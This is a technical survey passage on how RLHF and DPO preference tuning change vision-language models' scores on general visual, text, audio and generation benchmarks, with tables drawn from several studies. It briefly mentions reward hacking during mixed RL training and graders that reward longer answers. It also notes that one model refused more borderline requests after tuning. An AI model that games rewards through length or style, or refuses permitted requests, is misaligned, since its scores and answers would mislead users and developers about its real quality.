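LLaVA-RLHF could not have started from LLaVA-1.5, which *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced later. The two are easy to confuse because both combine a CLIP encoder with the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. But LLaVA-1.5 has a two-layer connector, while LLaVA-RLHF has a single linear layer. LLaVA-1.5 was also instruction-tuned on 665,000 examples, compared with 220,000 for LLaVA-RLHF, including questions about text in images and about particular regions of a picture.

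LLaVA-1.5 was already 9.9 points ahead of LLaVA-SFT+ on MMBench before RLHF, which narrowed the gap to 7.3. RLHF therefore raised the score by 2.6 points, while Li and colleagues found that their DPO model scored 0.6 points below its own starting point. These results do not support the claim that RLHF reduced general visual ability more than DPO did, and differences this small do not show that DPO reduced it either.

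Separate papers can also report different scores for the same model. Li and colleagues list LLaVA-RLHF-13B at 86.9 on POPE, while Sun and colleagues report 81.9. This five-point difference is larger than any change from RLHF that Sun and colleagues found on MMBench or POPE.

### A broader reward model

In a more recent test, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025, *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*) trained a reward model on preferences about text, images and video, then used it in PPO to tune InternLM-XComposer2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o supplied many of the preferences, and programs that compared answers with known solutions supplied others for mathematics and instruction following. But the reward during PPO came only from the reward model, so this was not RLVR, in which a check of each answer sets the reward directly.

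| Test | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| WildVision, open requests from users | 37.5 | 74.6 |
| MM-Vet v2, open questions | 45.8 | 54.8 |
| MMBench | 79.4 | 79.0 |
| MMStar, multiple-choice questions | 59.9 | 59.6 |
| MMMU | 42.9 | 44.1 |
| MathVista | 63.7 | 63.4 |
| MathVerse, problems shown only as images | 16.2 | 19.0 |
| MathVision, mathematics with figures | 17.8 | 18.8 |
| TextVQA, questions about text in photographs | 78.2 | 81.3 |
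| ChartQA, questions about charts | 82.2 | 80.5 |
| OCRBench, reading text in images | 69.0 | 70.0 |

The first two tests measure conversation, which the training aimed to improve. On the other nine, five scores rose, four fell, and the average rose by 0.7 points. ChartQA had the largest loss, 1.7 points, but with 2,500 test questions, two independent scores would have to differ by about 2.2 points to be statistically significant. Some of the small differences may also come from how the models were tested, because Zang and colleagues copied comparison scores from public leaderboards.

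The nine tests require the model to choose an option or give a short answer, so the result also shows that it could still answer briefly after improving greatly in conversation.

Zang and colleagues used PPO prompts that mostly concerned conversation and instruction following, but they included documents, mathematics and video so that the model would not get worse at them. The general tests therefore partly cover tasks the model was tuned on. The varied prompts also let the KL penalty restrain the model on more kinds of task. The experiment shows that RLHF with varied prompts can leave general scores roughly unchanged, but RLHF on conversation alone could have a different result.

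Answer length was also a problem for this reward model. Before training it, Zang and colleagues removed preference pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one. Without this filter, the tuned model's answers on WildVision grew from an average of 274 tokens to 361, and its scores rose on all four conversation tests (from 74.6 to 76.2 on WildVision). Zang and colleagues concluded that the graders favored longer answers, and kept the filter because they cared more about users than about benchmark scores. They did not report the unfiltered version's scores on MMBench or ChartQA, so the comparison does not show whether training for longer answers reduces visual ability.

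A second comparison suggests that the reward model's scores depended on more than length. When the reward model selected one of four answers from the tuned model, the WildVision score rose by a further 3.1 points, while the average length grew by only 9 tokens. On a benchmark for reward models, it was much less accurate on hallucination, identifying the better answer in 62.5% of those comparisons versus 84.7% of general ones.

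### Models trained on preferences and checked answers together

Some developers have recently combined RLHF with RLVR, which makes the effect of each hard to measure. *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Xiaomi, is unusually useful because it gives scores for a 7-billion-parameter model after SFT and after reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's team trained two reward models, one for text and one for images, on answers ranked by another vision-language model. During reinforcement learning, they used these reward models and also rewarded correct solutions to mathematics problems, correct counts, and accurate locations in images and videos. They used no KL penalty.

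Of the 49 scores that the report lists for both versions, 34 rose, 12 fell and 3 stayed the same. The table separates tests that resemble the RLVR tasks from some that do not.

| Test | After SFT | After mixed RL | Similar task in RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 57.9 | 60.4 | yes |
| CountBench, counting objects | 87.0 | 90.4 | yes |
| RefCOCO, locating a described object | 85.7 | 89.6 | yes |
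| Charades-STA, finding a moment in a video | 38.5 | 50.0 | yes |
| MMBench, English | 84.5 | 84.4 | no |
| DocVQA, questions about documents | 95.2 | 95.7 | no |
| ChartQA | 92.9 | 91.7 | no |
| OCRBench | 87.6 | 86.6 | no |
| Video-MMMU, learning from educational videos | 53.1 | 43.3 | no |

The clear gains in the first four rows probably came more from RLVR, which rewards checked answers, than from preference rewards. RLVR can raise visual scores even without images: *Magistral* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on text alone improved MMMU by 5%. Preference rewards may have contributed more to the rise from 47.2 to 54.7 on VibeEval, where a GPT model grades the answers.

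The Video-MMMU score fell by 9.8 points, while no other score in the report fell by more than 1.2. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the test has 900 questions. The training may have damaged the model's ability to learn from videos, or it may have changed how the model reasons or formats its answers on this test. The scores do not show which of these happened, or whether the preference rewards contributed.

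*MiMo-VL Technical Report* describes a conflict between tasks. Training on mathematics problems pushed the model towards longer reasoning, while training on counting and locating objects pushed it towards shorter reasoning. The combined run struggled to match the results of separate runs on single tasks. Xiaomi's team suggests three possible causes: the opposing trends in length, differences in difficulty, and reward hacking. So a model can do worse on a visual task than it would have if trained on that task alone, because the reward for another task favoured a different kind of answer, even if it still scores higher than the SFT version.

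Other developers combine even more methods. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes training that includes a reward model, RLVR and the merging of specialist models. The successor model went through SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation from several teacher models, according to *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). To isolate the effect of preference rewards in such a sequence, developers would need to train a second version without them, rather than only compare the first and last checkpoints.

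### Whether larger models escape the loss

Sun and colleagues conjectured that RLHF would not damage the general abilities of larger models. They had seen MMBench scores fall slightly at 7 billion parameters and rise at 13 billion, and Bai and colleagues had found a similar pattern in text models.

Two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend, especially when neither change is clearly distinguishable from chance. The models also differed in image resolution, which was 336 by 336 pixels for the larger one and 256 by 256 for the smaller. Both trained against a 13-billion-parameter reward model, which was larger than the 7B model but the same size as the 13B one. The reward model's relative size could matter, because in plain RLHF the 7B model lost 1.3 points on MMBench with a reward model of its own size and 3.2 with the larger one. On POPE, F1 fell by about a point at both model sizes.

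Both of the newer experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, so they do not test the conjecture. They do show that a model of that size can be trained with learned rewards without a broad loss, so avoiding one does not require a larger model. The models in *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) range from 9 to 106 billion parameters, but their reinforcement learning was meant to improve reasoning across many domains, so even a clear gain at the larger size would not show what preference rewards had contributed.

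## Does DPO against hallucination weaken general visual ability?

DPO against hallucination sometimes weakens general visual ability. In one run by Qiu and colleagues, a LLaVA-1.5 model scored 18 points lower on SEED-Bench after plain DPO. But other models, including some that started from the same checkpoint, scored about the same or slightly higher on general visual tests after DPO. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but the few controlled comparisons do not fully support any of them.

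### Plain DPO on 180,000 pairs

The largest preference set in Qiu and colleagues' study has about 180,000 pairs and comes from BPO (bootstrapped preference optimization), a 2024 project by another team. To produce rejected answers, BPO's developers either had a model answer with a weakened view of the image, which encourages guessing, or had a language model insert errors into answers. The pairs cover captions, general questions about images and questions about text in images.

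Qiu and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 pairs from each of two other datasets, VLFeedback and LLaVA-RLHF. VLFeedback contains answers from many models, rated by GPT-4V. LLaVA-RLHF contains the human comparisons that Sun and colleagues collected.

| Model and preference data | GQA | SEED-Bench | MME perception | MME cognition | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before DPO | 62.0 | 66.1 | 1510.7 | 307.5 | 63.8 |
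| with 180,000 BPO pairs | 45.3 | 57.8 | 1409.4 | 315.0 | 70.5 |
| with 10,000 VLFeedback pairs | 59.8 | 63.5 | 1368.5 | 294.2 | 72.1 |
| with 10,000 LLaVA-RLHF pairs | 60.7 | 64.5 | 1415.9 | 343.9 | 68.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, before DPO | 63.0 | 67.5 | 1496.7 | 308.9 | 71.2 |
| with BPO pairs | 60.9 | 53.5 | 1450.6 | 276.4 | 74.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, before DPO | 59.6 | 75.8 | 1580.4 | 406.4 | 80.0 |
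| with BPO pairs | 55.0 | 73.7 | 1545.4 | 364.6 | 72.9 |

All five tuned models lost points on GQA, SEED-Bench and MME perception. Even the smallest loss on SEED-Bench, 1.6 points, is larger than chance would normally produce. The smaller preference sets led to smaller losses on GQA and SEED-Bench, but not on MME perception, where tuning on 10,000 VLFeedback pairs lowered the score more than tuning on 180,000 BPO pairs.

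The training reduced hallucination on one benchmark but not on the other. On Object HalBench, which checks image descriptions for objects that are not in the image, the share of descriptions with such an object fell from 54.7% to 43.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 56.3% to 39.0% for the 13B model. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucination hardly changed for the 7B model and rose from 33.9% to 45.7% for the 13B model. The 13B model also lost 14 points on SEED-Bench.

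The 17-point loss on GQA needs a caveat. Qiu and colleagues did not train that model themselves but tested weights that BPO's developers had released. When they ran plain DPO on the BPO pairs at higher values of β, they got a different pattern:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B with BPO pairs | GQA | SEED-Bench | MME perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 62.0 | 66.1 | 1510.7 |
| β = 0.1 (released weights) | 45.3 | 57.8 | 1409.4 |
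| β = 0.2 | 58.5 | 47.9 | 1369.1 |
| β = 0.3 | 56.8 | 54.7 | 1387.1 |
| β = 0.4 | 58.9 | 55.4 | 1402.4 |

At the higher β values, the model lost 3 to 5 points on GQA but 11 to 18 on SEED-Bench. Part of the jump between β = 0.1 and β = 0.2 may come from other differences between the two teams' training, so the SEED-Bench loss, which was large in every BPO run on LLaVA-1.5, is better established.

A higher β should keep the model closer to its starting point, yet none of these runs returned to the original scores. GQA and SEED-Bench scores also moved in opposite directions between the first two settings, whereas a general decline in visual ability would probably lower both. The two tests require different answer formats, so a change in answering style may explain part of the pattern.

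A model can be trained on the BPO pairs without a large loss in general visual ability. DA-DPO, a DPO variant that gives easy pairs less weight, kept LLaVA-1.5-7B at 59.8 on GQA and 64.8 on SEED-Bench with the same pairs.

### Runs that kept or raised general scores

In *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) describe an early success, a model of the same name that they made by applying DPO to Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Chat. To build the preference data, they collected about 80,000 instructions on everyday photographs, documents, medical images, visual reasoning and other subjects. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 12, answered each instruction. GPT-4V rated every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and the answer with the higher average rating in each pair was used as the preferred one. Qiu and colleagues took the 10,000 pairs in their test from this dataset,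 called VLFeedback.

Silkie's MME perception score rose from about 1440 to 1540 and its cognition score from 362.5 to 397.1. The largest gains were in reading text, recognizing artworks, reasoning about code and translating text, while basic skills such as recognizing colors and positions changed little. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a longer account, also reports gains on MathVista (40.0 to 42.5) and MMMU (35.9 to 37.4).

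In *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) instead took answers from LLaVA-1.5's instruction-tuning data and had GPT-4o change only the part that mattered for the question. For a question about a room's flooring, "hard wood floors" became "carpeted floors". The rejected answer was therefore wrong but had nearly the same length and style as the chosen one. They built 30,000 such pairs and tuned six models on them, each with LoRA and a β of 0.1. They also fine-tuned the same models on the dataset without the preference signal. The table shows the oldest and newest 7B models.

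| Model | SEED-Bench | CV-Bench | MMStar | MM-Vet | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 66.2 | 62.1 | 32.6 | 30.9 | 35.4 |
| after SFT | 65.6 | 59.5 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 34.9 |
| after DPO | 66.7 | 62.9 | 34.7 | 32.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.7 | 80.1 | 61.9 | 71.0 | 50.9 |
| after SFT | 74.9 | 69.4 | 56.1 | 59.0 | 48.1 |
| after DPO | 77.8 | 81.1 | 62.5 | 72.4 | 50.6 |

CV-Bench tests counting and spatial judgment, and MMStar covers perception and reasoning. Wadhawan and colleagues report that VaPR models beat both their starting models and earlier preference-tuned models on eight of ten tests. MMMU was an exception, where the six models' scores changed by between −0.8 and +0.5 points.

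The SFT rows provide a supervised control, which most DPO studies lack. SFT on the good answers in this small dataset lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's MM-Vet score by 12 points, while DPO on the pairs raised it slightly. Wadhawan and colleagues suggest that supervised training on so few examples caused overfitting, especially in models that were already strong.

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) present the broadest human-labeled set. More than 50 annotators spent two months scoring and ranking answers to about 30,000 prompts, which yielded over 120,000 pairs. The prompts include long descriptions, short questions, multiple choice, safety and video. Zhang and colleagues modified DPO by making β larger for pairs that a reward model could separate clearly, and for some models they added an SFT term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer.

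| Test | LLaVA-OneVision-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MME, perception and cognition together | 1997 | 2025 |
| MMStar | 61.8 | 62.6 |
| VQAv2, short answers about photographs | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| DocVQA | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| OCRBench | 62.3 | 69.3 |
| AI2D, science diagrams | 81.4 | 81.2 |
| RealWorldQA | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| MME-RealWorld, high-resolution images, English | 48.4 | 47.0 |
| MME-RealWorld, Chinese | 54.0 | 53.4 |

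Two much smaller models showed the same general pattern of many small gains and a few small losses. InternVL2-1B's score on the Chinese version of MMBench rose by 13 points, while most of its other general scores moved by 3 points or less. That gain looks too large to come from better visual ability alone. The model may have become better at answering in the expected format.

### When two teams test the same weights

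Developers usually test their own models, so measurements by others are useful. Wadhawan and colleagues tested the released weights of several earlier DPO models based on LLaVA-1.5-7B. These included POVID, whose developers used GPT-4V to create rejected answers containing hallucinations, and CSR, which learns from feedback on its own answers. Both scored close to the starting model. On SEED-Bench, the starting model scored 66.2, POVID 66.3 and CSR 65.9. CSR's largest drop among the visual tests was 1 point, on CV-Bench.

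Li, Xie and colleagues tested POVID's released weights too, and got a less favorable result:

| POVID compared with LLaVA-1.5-7B | Wadhawan and colleagues | Li, Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 30.9 → 31.8 | 30.5 → 31.8 |
| MathVista | 30.1 → 30.6 | 26.7 → 26.1 |
| MMMU | 35.4 → 35.6 | 35.3 → 34.0 |
| SEED-Bench | 66.2 → 66.3 | not tested |
| MME perception | not tested | 1510.7 → 1423.9 |

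On both MathVista and MMMU, one team reports that the score rose and the other that it fell. Changes of this size on these tests are therefore weak evidence of how DPO affected the model.

The loss of 87 points on MME perception is harder to dismiss, and it fits with Qiu and colleagues' results on that test. Li, Xie and colleagues also found that LLaVA-RLHF scored much lower on MME than the supervised model it started from (1203.3 against 1315.7), although its MMBench score hardly changed. MME seems unusually sensitive to preference tuning of LLaVA models. Each of its questions ends with an instruction to answer yes or no, so a model can lose points by ignoring the instruction or by favouring one of the two answers. A model that lost nothing on SEED-Bench may still have lost points on MME.

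### Breadth of the preference data

SEED-Bench appears in enough of these studies to allow a comparison on one test:

| Starting model | Preference data | Change on SEED-Bench | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | BPO, 180,000 pairs | −8.3 | Qiu and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLFeedback, 10,000 pairs | −2.6 | Qiu and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-RLHF, 10,000 pairs | −1.6 | Qiu and colleagues |
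| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POVID | +0.1 | Wadhawan and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VaPR, 30,000 pairs | +0.5 | Wadhawan and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | BPO | −14.0 | Qiu and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | VaPR, 30,000 pairs | +0.5 | Wadhawan and colleagues |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Vicuna 7B | VLFeedback | +1.6 | Li, Xie and colleagues |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | BPO | −2.1 | Qiu and colleagues |

Both losses and gains occur on the same test and with the same starting models, so neither the test nor the starting model can fully explain the difference. The preference data or the training must also matter.

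Li, Xie and colleagues compared VLFeedback with RLHF-V, a set of about 1,400 human corrections to hallucinated answers. To match its size, they drew 1,400 prompts from VLFeedback and paired the best- and worst-rated answers to each. They tuned Qwen-VL-Chat on each set with the same procedure. Tuning on RLHF-V reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench but lowered scores on MME cognition and MM-Vet. Tuning on the VLFeedback sample raised scores on MME perception and MM-Vet, while MME cognition and MMHal-Bench stayed about the same. They attribute the losses to RLHF-V's narrow scope.

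This reading is plausible, and the experiment held the number of pairs and the starting model fixed. But the sets differ in more than scope. People wrote the corrections in RLHF-V, while the other set uses GPT-4V's ratings of answers written by other models. The prompts and the contrast between chosen and rejected answers also differ. Any of these differences could have caused the losses.

Qiu and colleagues' runs with 10,000 pairs allow a similar comparison, but the result was the opposite. VLFeedback covers more subjects than the LLaVA-RLHF set, which was collected mainly to reduce hallucination. Yet LLaVA-1.5-7B scored lower on GQA, SEED-Bench and both parts of MME when trained on VLFeedback than when trained on the LLaVA-RLHF set. The gap was only about a point on GQA and SEED-Bench, but nearly 50 points on each part of MME. Training on the LLaVA-RLHF pairs even raised the MME cognition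 score. A single run on each set cannot show that broader data are worse, but these runs don't show the expected advantage of broader data.

VLFeedback raised most scores for Qwen-VL-Chat and two LLaVA-NeXT models but lowered most scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Broad data are therefore not enough to prevent a loss of general ability.

DPO data may not need to include a type of task to preserve performance on it. Wadhawan and colleagues deliberately left multiple-choice questions, text reading and text-only tasks out of VaPR. LLaVA-1.5-7B still gained half a point on SEED-Bench, which is all multiple choice, and rose from 16.8 to 20.6 on ConTextual, which requires reading text in images. VaPR is still fairly broad, though, with ten kinds of task, from counting to captions.

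The MM-RLHF results partly support the breadth explanation. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored lower on all three tests of high-resolution and real-world images, and Zhang and colleagues note that their dataset has few very high-resolution images. But gaps in the data did not always lead to lower scores. The dataset also has no dedicated multi-image prompts, and the model still improved on both multi-image tests, by 0.3 and 1.3 points.

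### The number of pairs and the way they were built

Scores rose with more data in two experiments that each varied the size of a single preference dataset, which suggests that more preference training does not simply cause more damage. Li, Xie and colleagues found that Silkie's MM-Vet score stayed almost flat with less than a fifth of VLFeedback, then rose from 45.1 with one fifth to 49.9 with the full dataset. Wadhawan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 VaPR pairs, and it scored 66.1, 66.4 and 66.7 on SEED-Bench.

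Reducing the BPO set did not help much. When Qiu and colleagues removed the easiest half of the pairs before running plain DPO, the model scored 56.3 on GQA and 52.2 on SEED-Bench. Both scores are still far below the starting point, and the SEED-Bench score is also below the result with all the pairs. Total training does not distinguish the groups either. VaPR models went through their 30,000 pairs five times, for a total of 150,000, which is not many fewer than the 180,000 in a single pass through BPO.

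The rule for choosing the better answer seems to matter more. Li, Xie and colleagues kept the VLFeedback prompts and answers but replaced GPT-4V's ratings with simpler rules. They tried always choosing the longest answer and always choosing the one GPT-4V had written.

| Training of Qwen-VL-Chat | MME perception | MME cognition | MM-Vet | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1439.1 | 362.5 | 45.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
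| DPO, chosen by rating (Silkie) | 1539.6 | 397.1 | 49.9 | 42.5 | 37.4 |
| DPO, longest answer chosen | 1333.5 | 343.6 | 46.8 | 37.4 | 34.2 |
| DPO, GPT-4V's answer chosen | 1210.0 | 248.6 | 45.9 | 37.7 | 32.8 |
| SFT on GPT-4V's answers | 1582.5 | 333.6 | 50.7 | 38.9 | 34.3 |

With the same prompts and starting model, DPO gained 100 points on MME perception under one rule and lost 229 under another. Li, Xie and colleagues attribute the largest loss to the model giving detailed answers to yes-or-no questions. If GPT-4V's answer is always preferred, the model can learn to imitate GPT-4V's expansive style rather than what makes an answer correct. The difference between the rules is the strongest evidence that the contrast within the pairs matters, not only the range of subjects.

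This result is less certain than the size of the effect suggests. The 2023 version of the study reports different results for the same two rules. In that version, always choosing the longest answer lowered MME perception to 1393.8, but always choosing GPT-4V's answer raised it slightly, to 1460.9, instead of lowering it by a large amount. Ratings work best in both versions, but the amount of harm from the other rules differs.

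Wadhawan and colleagues compared three ways of building preference pairs, using the same training settings for each. They trained LLaVA and Qwen2-VL models separately on 10,000 VaPR pairs, the 17,000 public POVID pairs, and pairs built with SIMA, where the model writes both answers and judges them itself. The two answers in a pair differ in length by an average of 3 tokens in VaPR and 16 in POVID. The VaPR models usually did best. On MM-Vet, for example, Qwen2-VL-2B scored 53.3 before this training, 53.4 after training on VaPR, and about 49 after training on either of the others.

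During training, the model soon learned to separate POVID's chosen and rejected answers perfectly. Wadhawan and colleagues take this as a sign that it was telling the answers apart by length and style instead of content.

But on SEED-Bench, every model in this comparison stayed within half a point of its starting score, whichever pairs it was trained on. The choice among these kinds of pairs therefore makes too little difference to explain a loss of 8 or 14 points. BPO's rejected answers may be worse in some way that POVID's and SIMA's are not, but testing that would require training on BPO pairs with the VaPR settings, which none of these studies did.

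### Starting models and training settings

Stronger starting models seem to change less in either direction. LLaVA-OneVision-7B lost 2.1 points on SEED-Bench after training on the BPO pairs, far less than either LLaVA-1.5 model. In the VaPR experiments, which used the same preference pairs and almost identical settings for every model, the average relative gain was 6 or 7% for the LLaVA models and 1 or 2% for Qwen2.5-VL. The BPO comparison is less controlled because Qiu and colleagues updated all of LLaVA-OneVision's weights at a lower learning rate but used LoRA for LLaVA-1.5.

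However, a strong starting model does not determine the outcome. Zhang and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues both tuned LLaVA-OneVision-7B, with similar MME baselines of 1997 and 1987. MM-RLHF training then raised the combined MME score by 28 points, while plain DPO on BPO pairs lowered it by 77. The preference data differed, but so did the loss function and the effort spent tuning settings. Zhang and colleagues searched over five learning rates and five weights for the SFT term, which gives a method a better chance than a single default run.

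The learning rate can determine whether DPO weakens general ability. Wadhawan and colleagues found that a rate of 10⁻⁶ worked well, while 10⁻⁵ caused their models to lose earlier abilities. Li, Xie and colleagues used the higher rate for Silkie without this loss, but with a batch size of 256 instead of 32. So no single learning rate is safe in general, and a loss in one study may be due more to a poorly chosen setting than to DPO itself.

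The newer Qwen2.5-VL models also show mixed results. With VaPR pairs, the 3B version gained half a point on SEED-Bench and stayed level on POPE. When Qiu and colleagues trained it on 50,000 BPO pairs, its SEED-Bench score stayed level, but GQA fell from 62.5 to 56.4 and POPE from 88.6 to 80.6, even though they used DA-DPO, a variant meant to prevent such losses.

### The choice of tests and comparisons

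Each team's results tend to favor the method it proposes. Plain DPO does badly in the study by Qiu and colleagues, where it is the baseline for their own method, but DPO on a new dataset does well in the Silkie, VaPR and MM-RLHF studies, where it is the proposed method. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team naturally spends more time finding good settings for its own method and may choose tests that suit it.

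The Silkie, VaPR and MM-RLHF studies did not test on GQA, where BPO's released weights lost almost 17 points, and VaPR's ten tests also exclude MME. The MM-RLHF tests include VQAv2, which requires short answers like GQA's, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B kept its score there. Some losses could therefore have gone unmeasured, but missing tests do not explain why results on SEED-Bench differ between runs.

Some comparisons also use the wrong baseline. Wadhawan and colleagues list LLaVA-RLHF as a tuned version of LLaVA-1.5, so its 7B version appears to have lost more than 10 points on SEED-Bench. But LLaVA-RLHF started from a different, weaker model. The same confusion produced the supposed MMBench loss for the 13B version.

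MMMU is the general test on which even the favorable studies rarely show a gain. Four of the six VaPR models lost between 0.3 and 0.8 points on it, and both LLaVA-NeXT models tuned on VLFeedback fell slightly, though each loss is small enough to be chance. Wadhawan and colleagues suspect that preference tuning imposes an alignment tax on tasks that depend on knowledge, because it mainly teaches a model to be faithful to the image.

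*PEA-DPO* (2026) provides stronger evidence. Its DPO variant raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on the general tests MMStar (30.3 to 32.8) and AI2D (49.1 to 51.9) but lowered its MMMU score from 32.1 to 30.8 on the validation questions and from 35.3 to 33.4 on the test questions. The paper calls the MMMU performance comparable. But the test portion has about 10,500 questions, and at that size chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 1.3 points between two independent scores, so the 1.9-point fall is probably real, though small. Silkie's gain of 1.5 points shows that DPO does not always lower MMMU scores, although it was measured on a much smaller portion of the test.

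## What happens to text-only skills, audio and image generation?

The few experiments that measured these skills before and after preference tuning found more gains than losses. DPO on questions about images improved one model's text-only conversation and left another's image generation about the same. Preference tuning on text improved a third model's handling of long documents, but the model also refused many more borderline requests. A similar method slightly increased a speech model's transcription errors.

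### Repairing text skills with preferences about images

A vision-language model can lose text ability before preference tuning begins. LLaVA-1.5-13B was built on Vicuna, which scored 6.57 out of 10 on the text-only test MT-Bench. After visual instruction tuning, the model scored 5.99, lower than the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna (6.17), although its training data included about 40,000 text conversations. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to a lack of variety in visual instruction data, because questions about images mostly ask for descriptions, while text datasets also cover writing, reasoning, summarization and coding.

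They tried to repair the loss with preference data about images. About half of the 5,084 prompts were on scientific graphs, and the rest came from a dataset designed to reduce hallucination. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered each prompt four times, and Google's Gemini rated the answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The answer with the highest total score became the chosen one, and the rejected one had to score at least 2 points lower.

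Li and colleagues compared DPO with three kinds of supervised training on the same prompts. Standard SFT used answers that Gemini wrote. Rejection sampling used the best of LLaVA's own four answers. SteerLM added the quality ratings to the prompt, so that a user could later ask for an answer with high ratings.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | POPE | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
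| Vicuna-13B, text only | 6.57 | 81.4 | – | – | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 5.99 | 79.3 | 36.3 | 73.1 | 85.9 | 67.4 |
| after SFT on Gemini's answers | 5.01 | 50.2 | 36.5 | 63.7 | 85.0 | 65.4 |
| after SteerLM | 5.70 | 68.8 | 35.2 | 67.0 | 87.8 | 65.1 |
| after rejection sampling | 6.22 | 74.9 | 38.0 | 70.6 | 88.3 | 67.6 |
| after DPO | 6.73 | 86.4 | 41.2 | 79.1 | 87.0 | 66.8 |

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval contain no images, so DPO was not tuning the model for either, yet it raised both scores above Vicuna's. AlpacaEval counts how often a grader prefers the model's answer to that of an older GPT-3 model. DPO also raised the MT-Bench score, from 5.92 to 6.63, when Li and colleagues attached a random photograph to each question. The same preference data, whose answers came from the 13B model, raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's MT-Bench score from 5.87 to 6.23.

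Training on image questions did not restore text ability by itself, since SFT on Gemini's answers lowered scores by almost a point on MT-Bench and 29 points on AlpacaEval. Rejection sampling, which used the model's own answers, had mixed results on the two tests. The comparison gives DPO an advantage, however, because the supervised runs used a learning rate eight times as high, and a lower rate might have reduced their losses.

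### How much of the gain could come from the grader

DPO clearly raised the scores on all four tests that GPT-4 graded. On the two tests with fixed answers, POPE rose by about a point and MMBench fell by 0.6. A grading bias toward longer answers could produce this pattern. Li and colleagues also chose the DPO settings that scored best on LLaVA-Bench, which favors whatever style GPT-4 rates highly. They used Gemini for the preference ratings so that the same model would not both label the data and grade the results, but both models may rate detailed answers more highly.

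One of their experiments tested whether the labels mattered. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs and trained again:

| Share of pairs swapped | MT-Bench after DPO |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.73 |
| 25% | 6.35 |
| 50% | 6.26 |
| 75% | 5.99 |
| (no DPO) | 5.99 |

The score fell as the share of swapped pairs rose, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that Gemini's ratings carry a consistent signal. But with half of the pairs swapped, the labels contain no information on average about which answer is better, and the model still scored 0.27 above its starting point. With three quarters swapped, training mostly favored the answers Gemini had rated lower. If the labels explained all of the change in score, that run should have lost about 0.36, the amount gained with one quarter swapped, but its score did not fall below the starting point.

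Some of the gain may therefore come from the training rather than the preferences. Some may also be chance, because Li and colleagues ran each benchmark only once, and they count only 160 samples in MT-Bench. Assuming the grades have a standard deviation of 2.5, two independent averages must differ by about 0.55 to be significant. The full gain of 0.74 exceeds that, but the gain of 0.27 does not.

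The swaps also cannot separate the effect of quality from that of length. If Gemini tended to prefer longer answers, swapping a pair reversed the training signal for length as well as for correctness. A length-controlled comparison like the one Rao and Rachuri ran on Janus-Pro would help.

The original loss may have been partly a matter of style too. Li and colleagues suggest that a small preference set was enough because alignment mainly teaches a response format, while the knowledge comes from pretraining. A model that learned to answer image questions tersely would score lower on conversational tests, and a few thousand preference pairs could restore its fuller style. That would still be an improvement for people who want to chat with the model. But neither text test measures knowledge or mathematics separately, so the experiment does not show that DPO restored those.

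### Text-only preference tuning in Apertus 1.5

Newer models may lose less text ability during multimodal training, which leaves less to restore. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, describe Apertus 1.5, a Swiss family of open models that accept text, images and audio and answer in text. In a trial with the 8-billion-parameter version, they added about 3.9 million multimodal conversations to 3.5 million text ones during SFT, and the model's average score on 16 text tests did not fall. This suggests that multimodal training does not inevitably cause the loss of text ability seen in LLaVA.

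The DPO stage of Apertus 1.5 reversed Li and colleagues' experiment by using only text. Its roughly 246,000 prompts covered mathematics, code, conversation, safety and other subjects. The 8B model was trained with online DPO, writing new answers throughout training. It wrote 12 answers to each prompt, a judge model scored them for helpfulness, and the best and worst formed a pair. Used alone, this method made the 70B model's replies short and brittle, so the 70B model was first trained on stored answers from 24 other models.

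Xu and colleagues publish text scores for every stage. The "before" scores below come from the checkpoint after RLVR, where DPO started.

| Test | 8B before | 8B after DPO | 70B before | 70B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 37 text tests | 49.3 | 54.8 | 55.3 | 61.2 |
| Average of 6 held-out text tests | 50.2 | 52.6 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| MMLU, knowledge | 66.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 77.2 |
| MATH, mathematics | 39.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 52.8 |
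| AlpacaEval, conversation | 20.6 | 32.7 | 25.9 | 59.4 |
| HumanEval, code | 86.0 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 88.6 |
| BBH, reasoning | 69.1 | 71.1 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
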